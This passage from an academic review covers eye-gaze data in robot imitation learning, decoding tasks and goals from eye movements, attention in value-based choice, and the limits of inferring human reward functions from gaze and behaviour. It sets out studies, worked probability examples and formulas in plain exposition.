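Adding gaze data helped in every condition when people used their own hands, but was always worse than using no gaze data when they controlled the arm remotely. Ishida and colleagues point out that the robot already has sensors for its gripper's position, so knowing when a person looks at the gripper gives it little new information. They add that gaze divided between several things may be harder for a network to predict.

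Pani and colleagues' operators also controlled a robot remotely, with related equipment, but training with their gaze improved the robot's performance. The way the programs use gaze may explain some of this difference. During training, Ishida and colleagues covered the parts of the image far from the predicted gaze with a pattern, so a wrong prediction could hide the fork. Pani and colleagues left the image intact and used a very weak penalty to guide the model's attention. When they made the penalty much stronger, the robot performed much worse than one trained without gaze.

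### Machine-made substitutes

If gaze helps a robot mainly by pointing out relevant objects, a machine might be able to point them out instead. *AutoFocus-IL* (Gong, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model to do this. The model takes a sample of frames from a demonstration, describes the task and lists the objects that may appear. Another program finds those objects in every frame, and the vision-language model then selects the ones that mattered for what the demonstrator did. A map marks each selected object with a spot, and training penalises the network for activity outside the spots.

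In a driving simulator, this method scored 62.4 on routes the network had trained on and 30.2 on new ones, compared with 47.8 and 12.2 for plain cloning. It also scored about 2 points higher than the best of six methods that used human gaze. That lead is smaller than the standard errors of the method's scores, which were 3.9 and 2.8, which suggests that the substitute did about as well as gaze. It was still the best method when the researchers added icons of the driver's previous action to the image to induce causal confusion.

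When Gong and colleagues removed the map's faint spots marking where objects were in the last few frames, the score on familiar routes fell to 49.8, hardly better than plain cloning. On a real robot arm, the full method succeeded in 28 of 40 attempts and cloning in 8, but that test had no human gaze for comparison.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ActGaze*, did without an outside model as well. They first train a robot's network on demonstrations in the usual way. Their program then blurs one region of the image at a time and measures how much worse the network becomes at predicting the demonstrator's action:

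relevance of a region = error with the region blurred − error with the clear image

A second network learns to predict the relevant regions, and further training shifts the robot's attention towards them. On four high-precision tasks, such as plugging in a 24-pin connector, success rose from 77.0 to 91.5 per cent. The share of the robot's attention on regions that people had marked as relevant rose from 16 to 36 per cent. Zhu and colleagues did not compare their method with human gaze.

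Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their method inherits the first network's biases, and that repeating the procedure may not remove them. Human gaze does not share this weakness. Suppose a network has learned to brake when the dashboard light is on. Its error is 0.02 on a clear image, 0.30 when the light is blurred, and 0.03 when the car in front is blurred. The light then has a relevance of 0.28 and the car 0.01, so further training would strengthen the mistake, whereas the driver's gaze would have been on the car whatever the network had learned.

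Neither substitute could have determined where the ladle belonged. When the ladle is in the gap between a bowl and a plate, a vision-language model has no basis for picking one over the other, and a network that has learned to put it there could be relying on either. The people who placed the ladle knew which object they were using to position it, but only their gaze showed this in the recordings.

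## Guessing the task or the next goal from eye movements

In the experiment with the ladle, gaze helped a program choose between two objects it already knew about. A short list like this makes a goal much easier to infer, because the program only has to pick the task or object that best fits the eye movements. Researchers can then check its answers against the task the experimenter set. Even so, they have disagreed about how well this works.

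### The dispute over Yarbus's tasks

Yarbus's drawings suggested that a scanpath might show which question the observer was trying to answer. In 2012 Michelle Greene, Tommy Liu and Jeremy Wolfe tested this idea and reported that they had failed to infer the task from eye movements. They showed people black-and-white photographs from the archive of *Life* magazine for 10 seconds each. The viewers had to memorise the picture, or judge which decade it came from, how well the people in it knew each other, or how wealthy those people were.

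Greene and colleagues summarised each viewing with features such as the number of fixations, their average duration, the average saccade length and the share of the picture covered. Their classifier identified the picture and the viewer better than chance, but it identified the task only 25.9 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing. Human judges who studied the scanpaths could not identify the task either.

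Other researchers then found some information about the task in the same recordings. Borji and Itti (2014), in *Defending Yarbus*, identified the task 34.12 per cent of the time. Kanan, Ray and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting an observer's task using multi-fixation pattern analysis*, also did better than chance. Cole, Kuntzelman and colleagues (2021), in *Convolutional neural networks can decode eye movement data*, give the accuracy of that method as 37.9 per cent. Sadhu, Pandev and colleagues (2025), who later used the data in *Task Decoding based on Eye Movements using Synthetic Data Augmentation*, report 320 recordings, from 16 people and 20 photographs. An accuracy of 34.12 per cent is about 109 correct answers, when guessing would give 80. Luck would rarely produce such a difference, but a classifier that is wrong about two times in three is little use for telling what a particular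 person is doing.

Borji and Itti also ran their own experiment with Yarbus's seven questions. Twenty-one people looked at 15 scenes, including Repin's painting, and the classifier identified the right question 24.21 per cent of the time, against 14.29 per cent by chance.

Haji-Abolhassani's doctoral thesis, *Inferring Visual Task from Eye Movements* (2014), reported a much higher accuracy on Greene's four tasks, 59.64 per cent. Its main findings also appeared in an article with the supervisor, James Clark. Cole and colleagues list this as another reanalysis of Greene's recordings, but the thesis describes new recordings, in which five students did all four tasks with each of 64 photographs, for a total of 1,280 trials.

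Haji-Abolhassani built a separate model for each combination of photograph and task. The program groups the training fixations into between two and ten clusters, which might lie on the faces or on the objects on a desk. A hidden Markov model gives the probability of starting at each cluster, of moving from one to another, and of fixating at a given distance from a cluster's centre. To classify a scanpath left out of training, the program calculates its probability under each task's model and picks the task with the highest probability, which is Bayes' rule with all tasks treated as equally likely beforehand.

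| Analysis | Recordings | Information used | Accuracy (per cent) | Chance (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greene, Liu and Wolfe | Their own | Summary features | 25.9 | 25 |
| Borji and Itti | Greene's | Summary features, first five fixations, density of fixations | 34.12 | 25 |
| Kanan and colleagues | Greene's | Number and duration of fixations | 37.9 | 25 |
| Borji and Itti | 21 people, 15 scenes | As in their other analysis | 24.21 | 14.29 |
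| Haji-Abolhassani | 5 people, 64 photographs | Position and order of fixations in each photograph | 59.64 | 25 |

### Why the results differ

Summary features leave out what people looked at. In one of the photographs, people judging how well the sitters knew each other looked mostly at faces, while people judging wealth also looked at a telephone, a tie, a pipe and the things on a desk. Suppose two viewers each make 30 fixations, with the same average fixation length and saccade size, but one looks at the faces and the other at the desk. Their summary features could be identical, but a model of that photograph would easily distinguish them.

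The results with Yarbus's questions fit this explanation. Fačevicová and colleagues' classifier, which used the time people spent looking at each region of Repin's painting, was right about twice as often as Borji and Itti's, which covered 15 scenes. It also had data from far more viewers of a single picture, so the choice of features may not explain the whole difference.

A model built for one photograph can't be used on a new one. Haji-Abolhassani's program needs recordings of people doing all four tasks with a photograph before it can classify anyone else's scanpath on it. *A Data-Driven Approach for Comparing Gaze Allocation Across Conditions* (2026) also models each image separately, using one neural network per image, because its goal is to study individual pictures rather than generalise to others.

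The figure of 59.64 per cent may also be slightly too high, because Haji-Abolhassani tried several values for how widely fixations scatter around a cluster and chose the best one, 4.5 degrees, by its accuracy on the same trials. When the program instead assigned each fixation to the nearest cluster, accuracy fell to 31.54 per cent. Haji-Abolhassani takes this as evidence that a model must allow for covert attention, in which people attend to things they don't look at directly. But assigning fixations to the nearest cluster also discards their distance from it. If a task's model has clusters only on faces, a fixation on the telephone counts as a fixation on a face, with no penalty for the distance. This could explain much of the fall without any covert attention.

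Accuracy also depends on how different the tasks are. Henderson, Shinkareva and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting Cognitive State from Eye Movements*, distinguished reading, imitation reading, searching a scene and memorising a scene with an accuracy of about 75 per cent. Using only the averages and spreads of fixation duration and saccade length, they reached 68 per cent. However, they trained a separate classifier for each of their 12 participants. Cole and colleagues object that text layout makes the eyes move in a distinctive way. The classifiers may therefore have detected the text rather than the reader's purpose.

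When the tasks are more alike, personal habits can be easier to detect than the task. *The role of eye movements in perceiving vehicle speed and time-to-arrival at the roadside* reports a classifier that identified the observer 31 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent without training. For 12 of the 14 participants, a similar classifier could not tell which of two judgements about traffic they were making.

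### New people and new material

Recent studies report much higher accuracies, but not all of them show that a decoder would work on someone new. Sadhu and colleagues report 82 per cent accuracy on Greene's four tasks. On the 320 real recordings alone, their five classifiers scored between 28.1 and 35.9 per cent, much like Borji and Itti's. They then used a generator, a program trained to imitate the recordings, to make 1,600 artificial ones. They trained a classifier on 80 per cent of the combined real and artificial recordings and tested it on the rest.

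The test therefore included artificial recordings, about 320 of them alongside 64 real ones if it had the same mixture as the whole collection. The classifier could then have scored 82 per cent by getting 91 per cent of the artificial recordings right but only 35 per cent of the real ones. The artificial recordings were probably easier to classify, because they came from the same generator as those in the training data. Sadhu and colleagues report no separate score for real recordings and no test on new people or new pictures, so their result is not good evidence that decoding has improved.

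*Decoding Reading Goals from Eye Movements* (Shubi, Hadar and Berzak, 2024) gives the most careful test of generalisation. It uses recordings of 360 people reading newspaper articles. Half of them saw a question before each paragraph and looked for the answer, while the other half read for general understanding. The paper tests 12 models on new paragraphs, on new readers, and on both at once. Chance accuracy was 50 per cent. The table gives the accuracy of four predictors.

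| Predictor | New paragraph | New reader | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading speed | 59.0 | 58.9 | 60.4 |
| Gaze alone, as a sequence of fixations | 71.5 | 61.0 | 61.5 |
| Gaze alone, as a picture of the scanpath | 70.6 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| Gaze and text | 89.9 | 90.9 | 88.2 |

The two models that used only gaze did worse on readers who were not in the training data. Each person had the same kind of goal for all 54 paragraphs, so a model that recognised a reader from the training data could give the right answer without detecting the goal. With new readers and new paragraphs, the better of the two beat a prediction from reading speed by only four percentage points.

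The model that was also given the text performed nearly as well on new readers and paragraphs as on familiar ones. Readers tend to spend longer on long and rare words whatever their goal. A model with access to the words can allow for this and detect when someone lingers on an easy phrase or skips a difficult one. Modelling each photograph has a similar advantage, but the text model doesn't need earlier recordings of the same material because its network already encodes general knowledge of language.

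In *Crouching Task, Hidden State*, Touati and Fekete (2026) used eye-tracking features alone to classify which of seven conditions of a stress test new people were in, with 90.28 per cent accuracy. The conditions included resting with eyes closed, waiting, and doing arithmetic at three levels of difficulty. They differed in what was on the screen and how people had to respond, and everyone went through them in the same order. The classifier could therefore identify the condition without detecting how stressed anyone was.

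Touati and Fekete checked this by comparing classifiers with and without eye tracking. Across the whole test, the output of the classifier with eye tracking was much more closely related to people's reaction times. Within a single condition, adding eye tracking made no detectable difference to how closely the output was related to reaction times, correct answers or missed trials. The classifier could detect that someone was doing hard arithmetic, but not whether they were coping with it.

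### Updating a guess during action

In everyday activity, the list of possible goals often consists of objects, and the evidence arrives gradually. A program can start with a probability for each object and update it after every observation, which is called Bayesian filtering:

new belief in a goal ∝ P(observation | goal) × old belief in the goal

Suppose a person is about to pick up either a mug or a plate, with even odds. Each fixation has a 0.7 chance of landing on the goal and a 0.3 chance of landing on the other object. One fixation on the mug raises the probability that the mug is the goal to 0.70. Three fixations on it give

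0.7³ ÷ (0.7³ + 0.3³) = 0.343 ÷ 0.370 ≈ 0.93

This calculation assumes that, once the goal is known, the fixations are independent of each other. If the person looked at the mug once and the software split that look into three fixations, those fixations are one piece of evidence, and the probability should still be 0.70. Counting them separately would make the probability far too high.

The starting odds also matter. If the person picks up the plate four times as often as the mug, three independent fixations on the mug raise the probability that it is the next goal to only 0.76.

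Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, used this kind of filter to help people control a robot. Twenty people watched a camera feed on a screen and steered a robot arm with a game controller, picking three items out of a bin in a set order. The program considered six objects, which it knew in advance and treated as equally likely at the start. It combined the direction of the joystick with the person's gaze:

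new belief ∝ P(joystick direction | object) × P(gaze position | object) × old belief

The program used gaze only when the eye had been fairly still for at least a tenth of a second, which excluded saccades. It also kept a fifth of the old belief at each update, so that one stray observation would have less effect.

The beliefs determined how much the robot helped. The program measured its uncertainty by the entropy of the beliefs, scaled to run from 0, when it was certain of one object, to 1, when all six were equally likely:

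H = −(the sum, over all objects, of belief × log belief) ÷ log 6

The robot gave a weight of H to following the person's commands and 1 − H to moving towards the likely objects. At the start, H is 1 and the person has full control. If one object has a probability of 0.9 and the other five have 0.02 each, H is about 0.27, so the robot gives most of the weight to its own movement towards the object.

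People took an average of 4.40 seconds to retrieve an item with this system, compared with 11.22 and 24.70 seconds with two systems that based their help on distance. The program reached 90 per cent confidence in an object after 2.60 seconds on average. This confidence is the program's own estimate, and the researchers don't report how often it was correct. They also didn't test the filter without gaze, though they plan to, so the faster times could have come mainly from the joystick or from the way the robot shared control.

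The formula also assumes that gaze and steering are independent once the goal is known. If each alone gives the mug a probability of 0.70, together they give 0.49 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84. But if people steer towards whatever they are looking at, the joystick adds no information and the probability should remain 0.70.

People can also look ahead to their next goal. Those making tea looked at the next object before they had finished with the current one. Someone picking items from a bin in a known order may do the same, so a filter that assumes a single current goal could switch to the next item too early.

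### Predicting what the hands will do

*Gaze2HOI* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses one second of video from a head-mounted camera to predict what each hand will do in the following second. The prediction must include the action, the object, the part of the object, the purpose and the target. If the person is about to put something down, it must also mark the place.

The researchers trained a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on 5,132 short recordings and tested it on 1,321 others. An answer counted as correct only if every detail was right for both hands and any predicted destination was within 100 pixels of the true one in an image 1,408 pixels wide.

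| Model | Trained on this task? | Gaze information | Correct (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Yes | None | 72.67 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Yes | Dot marking the current gaze point | 80.85 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Yes | Maps of current and earlier gaze | 82.29 |
| GPT-5.4 | No | Dot marking the current gaze point | 39.21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | Dot marking the current gaze point | 25.66 |

Adding gaze raised the score by 9.62 percentage points, and marking it with a dot on the video was enough to get most of that gain. The more elaborate method uses maps that give more weight to recent and steady gaze, and adjusts the model's internal representation of the image where the person looked.

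The score without gaze was already high, because the video often shows a hand moving towards an object or holding one. Gaze particularly helped predict where people would put things, reducing the typical error from 51.2 to 35.2 pixels. This agrees with the tea study, in which a participant looked at an empty spot before putting the kettle lid there.

The low scores of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro don't show that general models are bad at using gaze. The Qwen models had learned the researchers' vocabulary and their way of dividing actions into details, while the general models had only instructions. Ma and colleagues also don't report how the general models scored without the dot, so we can't tell whether gaze helped or hindered them.

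The test also does not establish how well the trained model would work for new people. The researchers separated the training and test recordings in time, so that they shared no frames, but do not report separating them by person, room or object. The training recordings may therefore show the same people handling the same objects as the test recordings.

### Goal labels and reward functions

None of the decoders that choose from a list can identify a goal that is missing from it, because their probabilities add up to 1 over the goals on the list. Suppose the person in the earlier example wants a cloth that is lying beside the mug but isn't on the list. If the program counts looks at the cloth as looks at the mug, it would give the mug a probability of 93 per cent after three looks.

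Adding "something else" to the list helps only partly. If all three possibilities start out equally likely, and each fixation has a 50% chance of landing near the mug when the person wants something else, three fixations near the mug give the mug a probability of 0.69 and "something else" 0.25. The program assigns less probability to the wrong answer than before, but it still cannot identify the cloth.

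*Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading* (Hadar, Shubi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can infer a reader's question from eye movements, with and without a list of candidates. It uses recordings of 180 people who received a question before reading a paragraph. In one task, a model had to pick the person's question from three, two of which depended on the same part of the paragraph. In the other, a language model received only the paragraph and the eye movements and had to write the question. The researchers report considerable success at picking the question and some progress at writing it.

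The paragraph still narrows the possible questions a great deal, because the text must be able to answer them. Hadar and colleagues therefore compared the written questions with ones that language models produced from the paragraph alone. By contrast, a person in a kitchen may have a goal that nothing in view suggests, such as keeping quiet to avoid waking someone.

Even a correct goal label contains much less information than a reward function. The probability of 0.93 is the program's estimate of how likely it is that the person wants the mug, not of how much they want it. Suppose each step reduces the total reward by 1. Ann's reward is 10 for the mug and 4 for the plate, while Ben's is 10 for the mug and 9 for the plate. When both objects are equally close, Ann and Ben both go for the mug, so "mug" is the correct label for both despite their different rewards.

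Now someone moves the mug three steps further away, which lowers its value by 3 relative to the plate. For Ann, the mug is now worth 7 and the plate 4, so she still goes for the mug. For Ben, the mug is worth 7 and the plate 9, so he takes the plate. We can predict this difference from their reward functions, but not from the label "mug".

The experiments above could not have measured such trade-offs, because the experimenters told people which item to pick up, which question to answer or how to judge a photograph. Even if a decoder recovers the instruction, it doesn't measure how much the person valued the task, which they might have abandoned for a small reward.

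## What gaze leaves undetermined about reward

Different rewards or different states of knowledge can produce the same eye movements, as with glances at a full mug of coffee. The right experiment can resolve some of these ambiguities, but others remain however much gaze and movement a researcher records, because the competing explanations predict exactly the same data.

### Liking and relevance

In most choice experiments, people pick what they like best, so the option they like is also the one the task asks them to find. Sepulveda, Usher and colleagues (2020) separated the two in *Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value*. Thirty-one hungry people first bid money for snacks, which showed how much they valued each one. They then saw the snacks in pairs. In some trials they picked the snack they would rather eat, and in others the one they would rather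 not eat.

People looked longer at the more valuable snack when picking what to eat, and at the less valuable one when picking what to avoid. The pattern remained when the researchers left out the last two fixations of each trial, so it did not come only from people glancing at their answer before pressing the key. Thirty-two other people, comparing circles filled with dots, looked longer at the fuller circle when asked which had more dots and at the emptier one when asked which had fewer. Using looking time to measure liking would therefore reverse people's preferences in the trials where they picked what to avoid.

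Sepulveda and colleagues also prove that looking this way makes sense when there are more than two options. Someone picking the best of five snacks gains most from another look at one of the two that seem best, because reordering the bottom ones would not change the choice. Someone discarding the worst gains most from another look at one of the bottom two. With only two snacks, the calculation gives no reason to favour either. The researchers suggest that people carry over a habit from choices with more options, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

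The timing of looks may help to separate what people like from what is relevant to their task. In *Two systems drive attention to rewards*, Kovach, Sutterer and colleagues (2014) had 23 people choose which of two foods to keep in one block of trials and which to discard in another. In both blocks, gaze leaned briefly towards the preferred food about 0.4 seconds after the pictures appeared. When people were discarding, their gaze then turned towards the food they liked less. The earliest looks may therefore reflect liking, and later ones the task. But in the discarding block the early lean was reliable for only about 25 milliseconds, and it appeared in an average over many trials and people, so it could not show what a single look meant.

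Hazards attract looks too. In *Ecological Origins of Object Salience*, Ghazizadeh, Griggs and Hikosaka (2016) taught four monkeys over several days what followed each of many abstract patterns. Some patterns led to juice, some to nothing, and others to a puff of air in the eye, a bad taste or an eight-second wait. On later days, the monkeys saw four patterns at a time, with no consequences. They looked first at air-puff patterns more often than at neutral ones, as they did with patterns that had led to a lot of juice. They spent less time looking at the bad-taste and waiting patterns than at neutral ones. Yet when the monkeys had to choose, they avoided all three unpleasant kinds about equally.

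Dislike can therefore increase looking or reduce it. Ghazizadeh and colleagues suggest that the air puff was threatening while the wait was merely unpleasant. The monkeys' choices revealed the dislike. Their blinking also revealed it for the air puff, since they blinked more when looking at air-puff patterns, even though no puff was coming, but not when looking at the other unpleasant patterns. Eye trackers can detect blinks, so this evidence is easy to collect, but the effect may be specific to threats to the eye. Approach and avoidance are usually more obvious in people's movements, and on the virtual walkway people even fixated different parts of targets and obstacles.

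### Whether looking changes the choice

Looking may also affect how much an option counts in a decision. *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice* (Krajbich, Armel and Rangel, 2010) proposes that people build up evidence for one option over another until it reaches a threshold, and that an option counts for less while they look elsewhere. In this drift-diffusion model, a running total V starts at 0 and changes every millisecond. The person takes the left item if V reaches 1 and the right item if it reaches −1.

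While looking left: change in V = d × (left value − θ × right value) + noise

While looking right: change in V = d × (θ × left value − right value) + noise

Here d sets the speed, and θ is the weight given to the item the person is not looking at. Thirty-nine hungry people rated each food from −10 to 10 and then made choices. The model fitted their choices best when θ was 0.3.

Suppose the left food has a value of 5 and the right food 8. Looking left pushes V towards the left food at a rate proportional to 5 − 0.3 × 8 = 2.6. Looking right pushes it towards the right food at a rate proportional to 8 − 0.3 × 5 = 6.5. With equal looking, the right food usually wins. But if the person spends more than about 71 per cent of the time looking left, the average push favours the left food, which they like less. A researcher who inferred value from the choice alone would then get the preference wrong.

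In these data, the first look went to the better food only about half the time, and the length of later looks hardly depended on how much people liked the food they were looking at. So looks can predict a choice without being a good measure of how much the person liked the food beforehand. The model also implies that the effect of a look depends on whether the item is good or bad. If both foods have a value of −5, looking left changes V at a rate proportional to −5 + 0.3 × 5 = −3.5, which makes the person less likely to choose the food they are looking at. Krajbich and colleagues offered only foods that people had rated neutral or better.

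Brain activity provides some support for this account. *Overt visual attention modulates decision-related signals in the frontal cortex* reports that looking at an option amplified signals of accumulated value in an area involved in preparing movements. But the experiment on snacks to avoid suggests that looking doesn't simply add value. When Sepulveda and colleagues fitted a related model to those trials, the fit was poor if looking strengthened a snack's value in the model, but good if looking strengthened the evidence for picking that snack under the current instruction.

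Krajbich later helped find other problems with the account. *Behavioral Signatures of Post-Decisional Attention in Preferential Choice* (Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen, 2026) points out that if looking multiplies value, the last look should influence the choice more when both foods are very desirable, and people should look especially long at a food they choose against their own ratings. The original data show neither effect. In another model, people decide first and then look at their choice while preparing to press the key. This model explained several of the main findings, including why people tend to choose what they looked at last. It could not fully explain the link between looking time and choice, so some looks probably are part of the deliberation.

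The last looks before an action may tell us nothing about a person's reward that the action doesn't already show. If so, a program that treats the two as independent counts the same evidence twice.

Looking time can also reflect both value and uncertainty. Callaway, Rangel and Griffiths (2021), in *Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling*, calculated where a person should look to make good choices with little effort. It is best to look at options whose estimated values are both high and uncertain. A person could therefore spend equal time looking at two snacks because one seems delicious and the other is unfamiliar.

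### Priority and uncertainty

In the soft barrier model of driving, a look depends on a module's uncertainty σ and its threshold ρ, which is low when priority is high. Dividing the probabilities of looking at modules i and j and taking the logarithm gives

log(P(i) ÷ P(j)) = (σᵢ − ρᵢ) − (σⱼ − ρⱼ)

Adding the same number to σᵢ and ρᵢ leaves the first bracket unchanged, so a driver who is very unsure of their speed but tolerates that uncertainty will look at the speedometer exactly as often as one who is fairly sure but correspondingly less tolerant. Adding the same number to every ρ lowers both brackets by that number, so their difference doesn't change. Since these log odds determine every probability in the model, a researcher can't tell such drivers apart however many looks they record.

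Suppose the researcher measures the uncertainty separately, for example by covering the speedometer and asking drivers to estimate their speed after different delays. Rearranging the equation then gives

ρᵢ − ρⱼ = σᵢ − σⱼ − log(P(i) ÷ P(j))

Suppose uncertainty about speed is 0.4 times the square root of the seconds since the last look, and uncertainty about the car in front is 0.6 times the square root. A driver who checked the speedometer four seconds ago and the car one second ago has uncertainties of 0.8 and 0.6. If this driver is equally likely to look at either, the log odds are 0, and the threshold for speed must be 0.2 higher than the threshold for the car. Thresholds of 0.9 and 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, or 5.2 and 5.0 all fit. We can therefore infer that the car has priority over the speedometer, but not how much the driver cares about either.

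With some further assumptions, a researcher can also use Johnson and colleagues' formula in reverse to infer how fast uncertainty grows. Suppose σ starts from zero after each look and grows with the square root of time at an unknown rate. Looks after many different delays then show how strongly each delay affects the odds, and from this the researcher can work out both the rates and the difference in thresholds. But if some uncertainty remains after a look, it adds a constant to σ that the researcher can't distinguish from a lower threshold. The researcher could then mistake a driver who never quite trusts the speedometer for one who cares more about speed.

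To find the overall level of reward, a researcher needs to compare the tasks with something of known value. For example, drivers could earn a small payment for each letter they read on a screen beside the road. The more uncertainty about speed and distance they accept for the same payment, the less they value driving well relative to the money.

Reward and uncertainty might also affect different aspects of gaze. In *Reward Draws the Eye, Uncertainty Holds the Eye*, Koenig, Kadel and colleagues (2017) trained students to press one of two buttons in response to colours. Some colours earned 10 cents for the correct button and others 1 cent, while for a third group either button earned 10 cents half the time, at random. In other trials, the students searched for a diamond among circles, one of which often had a colour similar to those used in training. The higher the average reward for a colour,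 the more often it drew the first look. Once students looked at a coloured circle, their gaze stayed longest if the colour was an unpredictable one.

In other experiments, uncertainty also affected how often subjects looked, so we can't generally infer reward from the frequency of looks and uncertainty from their duration. When speed had priority, noise in the accelerator made drivers look at the speedometer both more often and for longer. Ghazizadeh and colleagues' monkeys looked first more often at patterns that gave an uncertain amount of juice than at patterns that always gave a fixed amount equal to the average.

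### Looks without a present purpose

The students in Koenig and colleagues' experiment knew that the coloured circles had nothing to do with finding the diamond, and they earned no money for searching. Even so, a coloured circle drew the first look in about 28 per cent of the trials that had one, compared with 56 per cent for the diamond. The amount of reward explained only a small part of this, since even the 1-cent colour often drew a look. Koenig and colleagues also describe experiments by Brian Anderson and others in which formerly rewarded colours still slowed people's searches after the rewards had stopped, so gaze can reflect what a person used to gain from something.

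People also look around when their task doesn't require vision. In Abeles, Amit and Yuval-Greenberg (2018), *Oculomotor behavior during non-visual tasks*, 20 people did mental arithmetic with a photograph on the screen. They started from a three-digit number and repeatedly added or subtracted 7. Correct answers improved their chance of winning a cash prize. In other trials, they looked at photographs to prepare for a memory test.

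The researchers scored each fixation on a saliency map, in standard deviations above the map's average. Fixations scored 3.53 on average when people were studying the photographs and 2.18 when they were calculating. Fixations taken from the same person's viewing of other photographs scored 0.46, so general habits such as looking at the middle explain only a small part of the effect. Subtraction was harder than addition but made no detectable difference. An observer who assumed every look served the current goal would wrongly conclude that the arithmetic had something to do with the people or objects in the picture.

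The experiment probably exaggerates how much saliency matters in such moments. Abeles and colleagues picked photographs for which a saliency model had predicted gaze especially well, and a cardboard tunnel blocked the view around the screen, whereas someone calculating at home can stare at a blank wall. Fixations were also more than twice as long during arithmetic (649 milliseconds against 298), which might help to identify looks that serve no visual purpose. But fixations also last longer when people need more information from a place, so duration alone can't identify these looks. Recording the same person in the same surroundings during an unrelated task, and subtracting those looks before estimating any reward, would help.

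Viewers sometimes look for information that they cannot use. Daddaoua, Lopes and Gottlieb (2016), in *Intrinsically motivated oculomotor exploration*, showed two monkeys a cue that signalled a 0, 50 or 100 per cent chance of juice. Three white shapes then appeared, one of which hid a second cue that revealed the outcome with certainty. A monkey could uncover what a shape hid by looking at it for 0.3 seconds. The juice came or failed to come at a fixed time, regardless of where the monkey looked.

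Both monkeys searched most after the 50 per cent cue, when they had something to find out. They also searched much more after the 100 per cent cue than after the 0 per cent cue, although they had nothing to learn after either one. Daddaoua and colleagues conclude that the monkeys wanted to reduce their uncertainty and also liked seeing a sign of juice. The monkeys don't seem to have thought that searching earned the juice, because after the 100 per cent cue they licked in anticipation even when they had not found the second cue.

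Sprague and Ballard's rule gives these looks no value, because the monkeys could not use the information. Active inference can explain the search after the 50 per cent cue, but its information term is zero after the 100 per cent cue. After the 50 per cent cue, one monkey skipped the search in 8.6 per cent of trials and the other in 56.5 per cent. A program that used search frequency to estimate how much each monkey wanted juice would give very different estimates for the two, but the second monkey may simply have found searching more effortful.

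### Information without a look

People and animals can also get information they need without looking at its source. In another version of the experiment with juice, the second cue was visible to one side from the start. How much the monkeys licked depended on this cue even in trials in which they never looked at it, so gaze data alone would not have revealed the cue's effect in those trials.

The brain must do some valuation before many looks, since the eye can't favour a valuable object that the brain hasn't evaluated at all. *Visual fixation patterns during economic choice reflect covert valuation processes* reports that this hidden valuation differs from the one that guides the choice. If so, even an accurate estimate of the value that attracts the eye could lead to a wrong prediction of which option the subject will take.

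The absence of a look is therefore weak evidence that a person doesn't care. Suppose that someone who worries about falling looks at a certain step on 60 per cent of their trips downstairs, that someone who doesn't worry looks on 30 per cent, and that both kinds of people are equally common. After one trip without a look, the probability that the person worries is 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.7), or about 0.36. After ten such trips, it is less than half a per cent if the trips are independent. But if the person has learned the staircase and now relies on memory, the trips are not independent, and that figure is far too low.

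Researchers can reduce this problem by making it necessary to look. Sepulveda and colleagues used a display that responded to gaze, so people had to look at both snacks to compare them. Such displays give a more complete record of gaze but are less like ordinary life. Researchers can also change something without warning, such as the height of a step. If a person adjusts their stride without having looked at the step, they must have seen or felt the change in some other way.

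### Many rewards for the same actions

A record of actions can remove some of these ambiguities, but it has its own. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that many reward functions explain any given behaviour. In the extreme case, if every outcome has zero reward, everything a person does is optimal. The softmax rules out this explanation for anyone who behaves consistently, because it predicts random choices when all actions have the same value.

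Other ambiguities are less serious. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, count the arbitrary scale of reward among these, because changing it leaves the order of a person's preferences the same. Adding a constant to all rewards is also harmless, but only if the person can't affect how long the task lasts. If they can, an extra 5 for every step gives them a reason to take more steps.

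A third change is harder to notice. In 1999, Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell showed that one can give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ as follows:

new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Each step adds the potential of the state it leads to and subtracts the potential of the state it leaves. Along any route these terms cancel, apart from the potential at the start, as long as the potential is zero where the task ends. The new action values are then

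new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

All the actions available in a state lose the same amount, so the best action and the softmax probabilities don't change.

In the example of the person carrying a mug of coffee to a desk, with a discount factor of 0.9, walking carefully earned nothing for the first step and 10 for the second. If the halfway point has a potential of 5 and everywhere else has a potential of 0, the first careful step earns 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and the second earns 10 − 5 = 5. At the start, walking carefully is still worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9, and hurrying is still worth 6. An observer therefore could not tell from any record of these walks whether the person wants only to deliver the coffee or also enjoys getting halfway.

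A change in the surroundings could distinguish the two people. If someone locks the door beyond the halfway point, the first person has no reason to set off, while the second will still walk halfway for the 4.5. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showing that observing optimal behaviour in enough different surroundings removes ambiguities of this kind.

Their own paper concerns an ambiguity that observing the person in new surroundings can't remove. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour, including mistakes and biases. Only the behaviour is observable, and any reward function can explain it if the researcher may choose any planner. The person with the mug may want to deliver the coffee and choose actions that achieve this, or may want to spill it and always choose the action that serves that goal worst.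 The second explanation reverses the signs of both η and Q in the softmax, so their product stays the same. The person could also want nothing and follow a fixed habit.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the odd explanations cannot be dismissed as too complicated when complexity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Reversing the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the program. The explanation by habit needs little more than a description of the behaviour. A realistic explanation is longer, because it has to separate what people want from their particular biases. The argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, and nobody has defined precisely what counts as reasonable, but it is hard to see what ordinary language would avoid the problem.

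Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that researchers have to assume something about how people pursue their goals and can't derive that assumption from behaviour alone. People evidently make such assumptions about one another, since they often agree on when someone is acting irrationally.

### Which of these gaze helps with

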